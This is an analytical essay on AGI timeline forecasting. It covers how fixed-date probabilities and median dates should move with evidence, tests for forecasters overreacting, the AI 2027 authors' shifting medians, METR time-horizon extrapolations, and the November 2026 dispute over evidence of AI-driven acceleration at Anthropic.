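Forecasts depend on who makes them as well as when. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, thirty-three superforecasters who used the same definition gave a 25 percent chance of general AI by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had engaged much more with AI, gave about 28 percent by 2030, though ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts probably explains part of the gap.

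### Fixed dates and moving medians

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving by the start of 2036, and expects next month's news to raise that figure. Then the forecaster already has a reason to raise it and should do so now. In general, today's probability for a fixed date should equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

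p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)]

If there is a one-in-four chance of a result that would raise a 50 percent forecast to 80 percent, the other results must lower it to 40 percent on average, because 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The rule restricts the average change, but a fall can still be much more likely than a rise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. His chances rise slightly each day without a gaffe and drop to zero if he makes one. The probability of reaching an AI milestone by a deadline instead falls gradually while nothing happens and jumps to 100 percent if the milestone is reached.

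A long series of small moves in one direction is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares such series on Metaculus to a stock that falls twenty days in a row, which investors should have seen coming. One explanation he considers is that the site combines new forecasts with old ones. If many people forecast 80 percent and events then cut the true chance to 10 percent, the combined figure will fall over several days as new forecasts gradually outweigh old ones. It can drift predictably even if everyone who updates does so correctly. But this lag is much too short to explain a fall that lasted years.

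The rule does not hold for medians. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a post by an AI forecasting company, says that "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update", and illustrates its discussion with a chart of medians. (Bayesians are people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.) Suppose an experiment next month has a 40 percent chance of showing that some method works. If it works, AGI arrives in 2030, and if not, in 2050. Today's median is 2050. After the experiment, the median will either stay at 2050 or move to 2030, so on average it will move eight years earlier. The forecaster can know this in advance without having made a mistake. The probability of arrival by 2030 still obeys the rule. It is 40 percent today, and it has a 40 percent chance of rising to 100 percent and a 60 percent chance of falling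 to zero, so its average stays at 40 percent.

Waiting pushes the median the other way. If the milestone has not arrived after s years and nothing else has changed the forecaster's mind, the new median is the time t at which the original curve satisfies

F(t) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

If the milestone has not arrived after three years, the new median is the date that splits the remaining probability in half. Suppose three forecasters all have a median nine years ahead on 1 January 2027. One has a constant hazard rate, which must be ln 2 / 9, or 7.7 percent a year, to give that median. The others are the narrow and wide lognormal forecasters from the earlier example. For the wide one, F(3) is 0.232, so the median moves to where the original curve reaches 0.616. That is 14 years after the start, or 11 years after the end of the three years.

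| | Constant hazard | Narrow lognormal | Wide lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in the first three years | 21% | 1.4% | 23% |
| Years to the median on 1 January 2030, if nothing has happened | 9.0 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| New median date | start of 2039 | early 2036 | start of 2041 |
| New chance of arrival by the start of 2036 | 37% | 49% | 35% |

The forecaster with a constant hazard can honestly say "nine years" in 2027 and again in 2030. The narrow forecaster expected almost no chance of the milestone by 2030, so three years without it give almost no new information. The wide forecaster gave it a substantial chance of arriving in those years, so when it doesn't, the median date moves later by more than three years. All three have followed the rule about fixed dates. For the wide forecaster, the original 50 percent is the weighted average of a 23 percent chance of ending at 100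 percent and a 77 percent chance of ending at 35 percent.

The same calculation changes how the recent Metaculus record looks. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the forecast of February 2025 gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by October 2026. Someone who held that forecast and learned nothing for twenty months except that the milestone had not arrived should have moved the median to where the original curve reached 62.5 percent, in about 2033 or 2034. The actual median in the second half of 2026 was November 2030. It had moved seven months later since February 2025, which looks like a slight loss of confidence, but it was about three years earlier than waiting alone would have made it. On balance, the news of those months had made forecasters expect general AI sooner. (Some of the difference may come from new people joining, since the number of forecasters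 grew from about 1,500 to 1,900.)

### Learning from non-arrival

A constant hazard makes sense when we know the rate of an event, as with radioactive decay. Nobody knows the rate for AGI, so each year without it is some evidence that it is hard to build. Laplace's rule of succession accounts for this evidence, but its starting probability is absurdly high. Applied in 1956, when the field was founded, it would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

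In 2021 Tom Davidson published a more careful version, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use a little common sense about research and nothing about how AI works. The user chooses a probability q of success in the first year and a number v of "virtual successes", which measures how firmly to hold that initial estimate. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

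1 / (1/q + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case with q = 1/2 and v = 1. With q = 1/100 and one virtual success, 100 years without success halve the annual chance to 1 in 200, while with ten virtual successes the chance falls only to 1 in 110.

This choice also determines how the median date moves as years pass without the milestone. With one virtual success, each such year makes the remaining wait a year longer, so the median date moves two years later. With ten, each such year lengthens the wait by less than a month, which is close to what a constant hazard would give. Two people could therefore disagree about how quickly a date should recede simply because one is more confident in their initial estimate.

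To choose q, Davidson looked at how often other ambitious efforts had succeeded, including attempts by researchers in serious fields to build particular technologies and attempts to resolve famous mathematical conjectures. The results depend heavily on which efforts count as comparable, and also on what counts as one attempt. With one attempt per calendar year since 1956, the central estimate was a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. The estimate was 8 percent when each 1 percent growth in total research effort counted as an attempt, and 15 percent when each 1 percent growth in the computing power used for the largest AI system did. Davidson weighted the three equally and, after further adjustments, arrived at 8 percent.

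In the computing version, the weight of three uneventful years depends on how much computing power grew. A tenfold increase amounts to about 231 attempts. If that happens in three years without producing AGI, the failure counts for far more than three calendar years would, but the chance of success in those years was also far higher to begin with.

The framework does not account for how close existing systems are to AGI. Davidson acknowledged that this probably made its near-term probabilities too high, because AI was then nowhere near AGI. In 2026, people argue over whether existing systems already qualify, so the omission more likely makes those probabilities too low. The framework is still a useful baseline. Time passing without AGI can only push a median date later, so the fall from fifty years to five must have come from other evidence, and anyone defending that change has to say what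 the evidence was.

### How much movement is too much

Even without knowing what evidence forecasters saw, one can check whether they changed their minds too often. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For someone who updates correctly, the two must match on average:

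expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof is one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to p′, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero because p′ equals p on average. No uncertainty is left once the event has either happened or not, so the expected movement over a question's whole life is the initial p(1 − p).

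Consider a forecaster whose probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date goes through these values:

| Probability | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 45% | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |
| 60% | 0.0225 | 0.24 |

The movement adds up to 0.125, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. This gap resembles overreaction but doesn't prove it, because the equality holds on average over all the paths that could have occurred, and any one path can depart from it a long way. The expected total movement was 0.25. The actual total will be 0.285 if the milestone arrives in time and the forecast moves to 100 percent, or 0.485 if it doesn't and the forecast moves to zero.

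For a single question that starts at 50 percent, total movement above 5 is enough to reject correct updating with 95 percent confidence. Movement is never negative, so if more than 5 percent of paths exceeded 5, the average would exceed the 0.25 expected under correct updating. A finer argument lowers the threshold to 2.69, and numerical work by Augenblick and Rabin suggests that the true value is near 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take about 33 swings of 20 percentage points each. One question can never show that a forecaster moved too little, because a correct forecaster's probability may rise in tiny steps, as the politician's does.

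A series of dates is even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no pattern of changes in an expected value is suspicious by itself, because large swings are normal if the possible outcomes are far enough apart. Medians don't even have to satisfy the rule about average changes. To apply the test to Metaculus, one has to convert its moving dates into probabilities that general AI will arrive by a fixed date.

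April 2030 is a convenient date to track because it was the median forecast in February 2025. Drawing straight lines between the published quartiles gives the chance of general AI by then as 50 percent in February 2025, 33 percent in October 2025, 32 percent in June 2026 and about 44 percent in the latest forecast. The squared changes add up to about 0.04. The true total is higher because four readings miss the changes between them, but it would have to be about thirty times higher to reach even the lowest threshold. The median's move of three years and most of the way back therefore does not show overreaction.

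Whether the much larger fall between 2020 and 2025 was reasonable depends on how broad the forecast was at the start. A lognormal with a median of 50 years and the wide spread of 1.5 gives about a 14 percent chance of arrival within ten years. If forecasters update correctly, a 14 percent probability will at some point reach 50 percent in at most 28 percent of cases (14/50), so the fall would have been surprising but not extraordinary. With the narrow spread of 0.5, the initial chance was 0.06 percent and the limit is about one in 800, so the forecasters would almost certainly have been badly overconfident in 2020. The quartiles from February 2025 imply a spread of roughly 1.4 to 1.7. If the 2020 forecast was about as broad, the fall is compatible with reasonable forecasting.

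Evidence of overreaction has to come from many questions together. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others.

Vasco Grilo applied the test to Metaculus in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023), using the second half of each question's life for 5,335 questions. On the 199 questions about AI, average movement was 0.0219 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0144, an excess of about 50 percent. For all questions the excess was about 25 percent. Grilo concluded that the data could not rule out correct updating, but he averaged tests on single questions, which rarely have enough movement to fail. Augenblick and Rabin recommend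 their main test only when total movement is at least 3. The AI questions total about 4.4 but average only 0.02 each, so a pooled test might have detected a departure from correct updating, though it would have needed a cleaner sample. Grilo's sample includes questions about dates and quantities, for which p(1 − p) is the wrong measure of uncertainty, and AI questions tend to move together because the same news affects them. FutureSearch found that prominent forecasters also moved together. Most of those who changed their medians during 2025 moved them later, and all who did so in the first months of 2026 moved them earlier.

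Forecasters may also make both kinds of error, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Forecasters of AGI mostly receive weak evidence, such as another model release or benchmark score, and occasionally something much stronger. If they behave like the people in that research, they would change their forecasts too much from month to month but too slowly after a real breakthrough.

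## The AI 2027 authors' medians from 2018 to August 2026

When the Metaculus median moves, part of the change may come from new people joining. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that following individual forecasters avoids this problem. Two people with unusually full records are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They are among the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which an AI company automates its coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. They have published their medians for AGI along with reasons for many of the changes:

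| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | about 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027, then 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
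| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 18 months earlier | about 18 months earlier |

### How solid the early figures are

The first two medians in the table are Lifland's guesses, because Kokotajlo never stated them. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40 percent. When the AI Futures Project compiled the record in January 2026, Lifland guessed that these figures meant medians of "something like" 2070 and 2050. The 2070 guess depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. A lognormal with 30 percent by 2040 has its median in 2047 if its spread is 0.5, and in 2066 if its spread is 1.5. The 2050 guess depends less on the shape because 40 percent is closer to 50, and the same two spreads give medians of 2043 and 2049.

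The milestone also changed. The authors now use AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Kokotajlo's figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", and one of his from 2023 was for the automation of 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Lifland's 2060 came from another forecaster's numbers, which Lifland described as roughly similar to his own. Both men's medians fell too far for these differences to explain the fall, but they could partly explain Kokotajlo's apparent drop of twenty years within 2020.

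Their reasons include evidence, arguments and the influence of people around them. In 2021 Lifland gave less weight to short timelines because he thought the AI safety field attracted people who held them. In 2022 he moved his median to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one covering many academic subjects. He has forgotten exactly why he moved it to 2038 and then to 2035, but suspects that the second change came partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

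Lifland explained Kokotajlo's 2027 median in *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Around the start of 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI would still be short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued. He moved to 2028 in February 2025 because Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had convinced him that AI would still have several gaps to close after mastering the benchmarks.

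### Four dates from one forecaster

By the time *AI 2027* came out, its title no longer matched lead author Kokotajlo's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team had kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

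A forecast that comes from a model has two more dates that people can confuse with these. Suppose a milestone requires two steps, one after the other. Each takes 1 year with 45 percent probability, 2 years with 15 percent, 5 years with 20 percent and 10 years with 20 percent. These are the four dates:

- The most likely total is 2 years, which happens when both steps take a year (0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 percent).
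- The median for each step is 2 years, so running the model with every parameter at its median gives 4 years.
- The median total is 6 years, because there is a 36 percent chance of finishing within 4 years and a 54 percent chance of finishing within 6.
- A forecaster who thinks the model leaves out obstacles worth another 2 years has an all-things-considered median of 8 years.

The second and third dates differ because a delay in either step makes the total long, and the total is short only if both steps are quick. If the distributions were symmetric, the first three dates would coincide.

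Lifland's own forecasts show the same spread. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario, the milestone was a "superhuman coder". This was AI that could do all of a leading company's coding, with thirty times as many agents as the company had engineers, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer. For the simpler of two models, Lifland's figures were:

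| Quantity | Date |
|---|---|
| Modal year | 2026 |
| Every parameter at its median | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| Median of all the model's runs | August 2027 |
| All-things-considered median | 2030 |

The second row has two dates, one for each setting of the model's switch for whether growth accelerates, because an on-off switch has no median setting. Lifland correctly suspected that the models contained mistakes, so he put his final median later than either model's.

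According to the AI Futures Project, some of the newspapers that mixed up these quantities in January 2026 also wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's parameters. The authors admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new modes very prominently. They wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

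The confusion made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. One reader who commented on the new model saw "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and lost some trust in the forecasters. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The models behind these dates start from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives AI systems a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person, or estimates this where no one has done the task. AI systems nearly always succeed at tasks that take people less than a minute, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against task length to each system's results. The task length at which the curve crosses 50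 percent is the system's 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of 14 hours, roughly the latest figure when Filan interviewed Lifland, means the system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 14 hours, though the system itself may take much less time.

An 80 percent horizon works the same way but is about five times shorter. In early 2025 the longest was 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on only a few systems.

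In the simpler 2025 model, Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need an 80 percent horizon of ten years of work, or 20,000 hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. He put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. If that stays constant, AI reaches the required horizon after 73 months, in spring 2031.

The other main possibility in the model was superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. Then n doublings take

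4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

For 16.3 doublings this is 37 months, which brings the date forward to spring 2028. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028. If the required horizon is a thousand times longer, steady growth takes almost four more years to reach it, while accelerating growth takes five more months. (The full model also added time for making the AI faster and cheaper, and subtracted time because AI would speed up research.)

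In April 2025, Lifland gave steady growth and accelerating growth a 45 percent probability each, and slowing growth 10 percent. In the later model he raised acceleration to 90 percent. His main argument is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, and a quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. He also thinks that going from a hundred-year project to a five-hundred-year one requires few new skills, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many.

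A physicist who commented on the model objected that any finite system has a finite horizon, and that AI could surpass people long before its horizon became infinite. Chess programs became unbeatable without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo replied that it was reasonable to combine steady growth with a shorter required horizon, and that the model's settings allow this. The two sides could therefore agree about the future of AI and still disagree about the shape of the curve, but they would have to settle its shape to get a date from it.

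### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both earlier models. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. This is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because the AI only has to replace the engineers, without being thirty times as fast and numerous. But no company actually has to choose between its engineers and its AIs, as a reader complained. Lifland acknowledged the weakness but said the alternatives the team had considered all seemed worse.

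The model produces a date for AC in several steps:

1. It relates past time horizons to effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data.
2. It extends this relationship to the horizon that AC is assumed to require, which gives the effective compute required.
3. It projects when the leading company will have that much, given the growth of its computing power and research staff and the help its researchers get from AI.
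4. It repeats the calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from the forecaster's distributions, and so produces a distribution of dates.

Projecting the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time allows the horizon's growth rate to change over time. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending and staff at recent rates for long, so without automation the horizon would grow more slowly in the 2030s. If AI speeds up research, the horizon could grow faster.

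After AC, the model tracks improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes all human researchers at the company obsolete. The model then estimates how fast AI improves itself until it reaches TED-AI and then superintelligence. The authors describe their translation from research skill to general ability as very rough.

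They then adjust the model's results. In January 2026, Lifland set his final median for AC about a year and a half later than the model's, to account for possible errors and shortages of training data. He set his final median for TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median for timelines but widened the distribution in both directions, even though his intuition was that AC was less than five years away.

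### Corrections, new parameters and new data

Most of the 2025 shift towards later dates came from finding mistakes. The original models assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But researchers use up the easier ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. In May 2025, after suggestions from an outside critic, Lifland made changes that moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Allowing for diminishing returns to research accounted for 13 of those 18 months.

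The code also had a bug. In one illustrative case, research was supposed to be going 1.87 times as fast as without AI at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code's formula gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug shifted the median by about nine months.

The December 2025 model moved the superhuman coder back by five years, from January 2027 to December 2031, in a comparison that set Lifland's parameters to their medians and assumed accelerating growth in both models. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years to a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone, one to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and one to including the computing power needed for experiments. The last year came from other changes in parameters. Only about 0.6 years of the five came from time horizons having grown more slowly than expected. (These figures overlap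 with the May corrections, because both comparisons start from the original model.)

Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, mainly, he said, because of corrections and early results from the new model. Readers who had relied on the old model should have moved their forecasts too. Readers with independent forecasts had little reason to move by four years, because they had learned mostly that one argument for short timelines was weaker than it looked. Kokotajlo based his move to 2030 more on events in the world, which he thought were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

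In the spring of 2026 the medians reversed direction and moved earlier, and new evidence accounted for much more of the change than it had before. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added three new AI systems and METR's revised measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both put the doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut it to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon required for AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had impressed him. This second change was a judgement that no measurement required. Together the changes moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

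### Why the authors looked for other anchors

By then, Kokotajlo thought AC required an 80 percent horizon of one year and Lifland thought it required 125 years. Lifland calculated how much this disagreement affected the forecast. With Kokotajlo's median parameters, AC arrived in June 2028. Adopting Lifland's doubling time moved it to October 2028, and adopting his required horizon as well moved it to December 2029, within a month of the date from all of Lifland's parameters. A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The longer required horizon delayed AC by only 14 months because the doublings get faster in the model.

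The dates therefore depend less on the required horizon than one might expect, but only because they depend so much on the assumed acceleration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for this dependence. One of the model's 33 parameters controls acceleration, and changing it alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced acceleration with steady growth and kept his other parameters the same, which delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

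Nobody has measured that parameter directly. Lifland told Filan that he set it mostly by asking himself how much harder some task lengths are than others, with some weight on fitting past data. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get an infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland accepted that forecasts would depend on intuition until people agreed on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels meant.

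METR was also running out of tasks long enough to measure the best systems, which by 2026 were close to the top of its range. To extend the range, it has to find tasks that take people longer and pay skilled people to do them. The people timed on the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those timed on the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits the curve, a system that improves on some tasks can also get a shorter horizon. Kokotajlo suspected that these last two flaws made little difference, but he was nervous about relying so much on one trend.

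Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of estimating the effective compute that AC requires. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and extends its growth to the level expected at AC. The other relates the leading AI developer's revenue to AI capability, using a guess at how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Each author weights the three methods differently, and as a group they rely most on uplift.

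Uplift is closer to what the milestone means. If AI can replace all the engineers, it must already be speeding them up enormously, so the required uplift is less uncertain than the required time horizon, which could be one year or 125. Present uplift is harder to establish. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff was a factor of 4, and Kokotajlo settled on a factor of 2. Revenue is easier to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

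All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share the same projection of effective compute and the same people chose the parameters. The authors tried to avoid looking at the results while choosing the parameters, though Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his.

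### A forecast for the fastest feasible development

These were the all-things-considered forecasts for AC in August 2026, including those of Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his for the first time:

| | 10 percent by | 50 percent by | 90 percent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

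Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, but their 90 percent dates are forty years apart. Lifland's tail matters a lot for interpreting his median, because all the forecasts in the table are now conditional. Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates no longer apply if a government restricts training or the companies agree to slow down.

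It had been unclear whether the earlier forecasts carried such a condition. *Timelines Forecast* assumed no catastrophe, no major supply chain disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, but its all-things-considered figures were supposed to account for geopolitics. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project said its final forecasts were about "what will happen in the world". In August 2026 the authors admitted that they hadn't thought much about the question, and that some of them had been assuming no slowdown while their supplementary materials implied the opposite. They chose the conditional version because they thought it more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

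To see how much the condition can affect a median, suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push AC past all the dates in question. As with the LEAP panel's forecast, the overall median is then the date when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.75, or 66.7 percent. We can estimate that date by fitting a lognormal curve, measured from August 2026, to each forecaster's median and 90 percent date. Kokotajlo's overall median falls around the start of June 2028, less than seven months after his conditional median. Lifland's falls in September 2034, more than four and a half years after his conditional median. The same chance of a slowdown delays Lifland's median more because his probability rises much more slowly after 2030.

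The authors' earlier medians are therefore hard to compare with the new ones. Between April and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about six. The new condition could explain part of either forecaster's shift, but only if he had previously allowed for slowdowns. The authors didn't state in their published explanations what each of them had assumed. Extending the table of medians past April 2026 would require each author's estimate of the chance and length of a slowdown, or his old forecasts restated under the new condition.

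## The November 2026 dispute over how far to update

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI much faster than before. Five days later, the *AI 2027* authors moved their August forecasts for the automation of AI research earlier by a year or more, less than three months after publishing them. Other forecasters read the same report and barely changed theirs, and one who had at first largely accepted its findings soon had doubts.

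### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

A few METR researchers, together equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

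The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier results or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

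METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

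Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, according to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the argument.

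For most readers, the new evidence is mainly that METR, a careful outside group, saw confidential data and judged the speed-up to be about twofold. That judgment deserves considerable weight. METR has criticised Anthropic before and took no payment from it, apart from free use of its models for the work. But treating "twice as fast" as a measurement ignores METR's own uncertainty, and a 1.3-fold speed-up would have very different implications for 2027 than a threefold one.

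### From a doubling to a forecast for 2027

METR's two headline figures are that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. If the causes add, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If they multiply, the figure is 2^0.8, or 1.74. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7, which they calculated was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

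They had not expected this. Their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which were the most aggressive.

The paper focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. A company past this point might still keep its human researchers, because people and AI together could do better than AI alone, so layoffs would be a poor test of whether SAR had arrived.

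In August Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's forecast had moved earlier by at least two years, since his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030. The authors' individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI, which can match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

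They reached these figures partly by filtering their old model. They left its structure and parameter distributions alone, but kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR's estimates implied. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, using only the November 2026 speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
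| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

Most of the extrapolations do not allow for AI speeding up its own development any further, so their dates could be too late. The paper also warns that the staff's estimates may be too optimistic, which would make the last date too early. Nearly all the methods also rely on roughly one year of evidence from one company, Anthropic. If that year was unusually good for some temporary reason, several of the dates would be too early.

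### Filtering 1,000 imagined runs

Suppose that a model produces 1,000 runs, each with its own speed-up for November 2026 and its own date for SAR. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 is close to the limit that the authors reported:

| AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 | Runs | Runs with SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 600 | 30 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 280 | 70 |
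| 1.5 to 1.7 | 85 | 45 |
| 1.7 or more | 35 | 30 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 175 |

Before the filter, the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 17.5 percent. Keeping only the runs with a speed-up of at least 1.7 raises it to 86 percent, or 30 out of 35. The forecast is much earlier because the 965 discarded runs included most of those with slow progress, not because any run changed.

This is the ordinary way to learn from an observation, and it would be right if we had observed a speed-up of 1.7 directly and trusted the model. Neither condition holds. METR estimated the total speed-up with a wide margin and then guessed how much of it came from AI. A gentler filter would weight each run by how likely METR's report would be if that run were true. Suppose the report is 80 percent as likely with a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 as with one of 1.7 or more, 30 percent as likely with 1.2 to 1.5, and 5 percent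 as likely below that. The chance of SAR by the end of 2027 then rises to 41 percent, less than half the figure from the strict filter. Runs with modest speed-ups are so numerous that they still matter at reduced weight.

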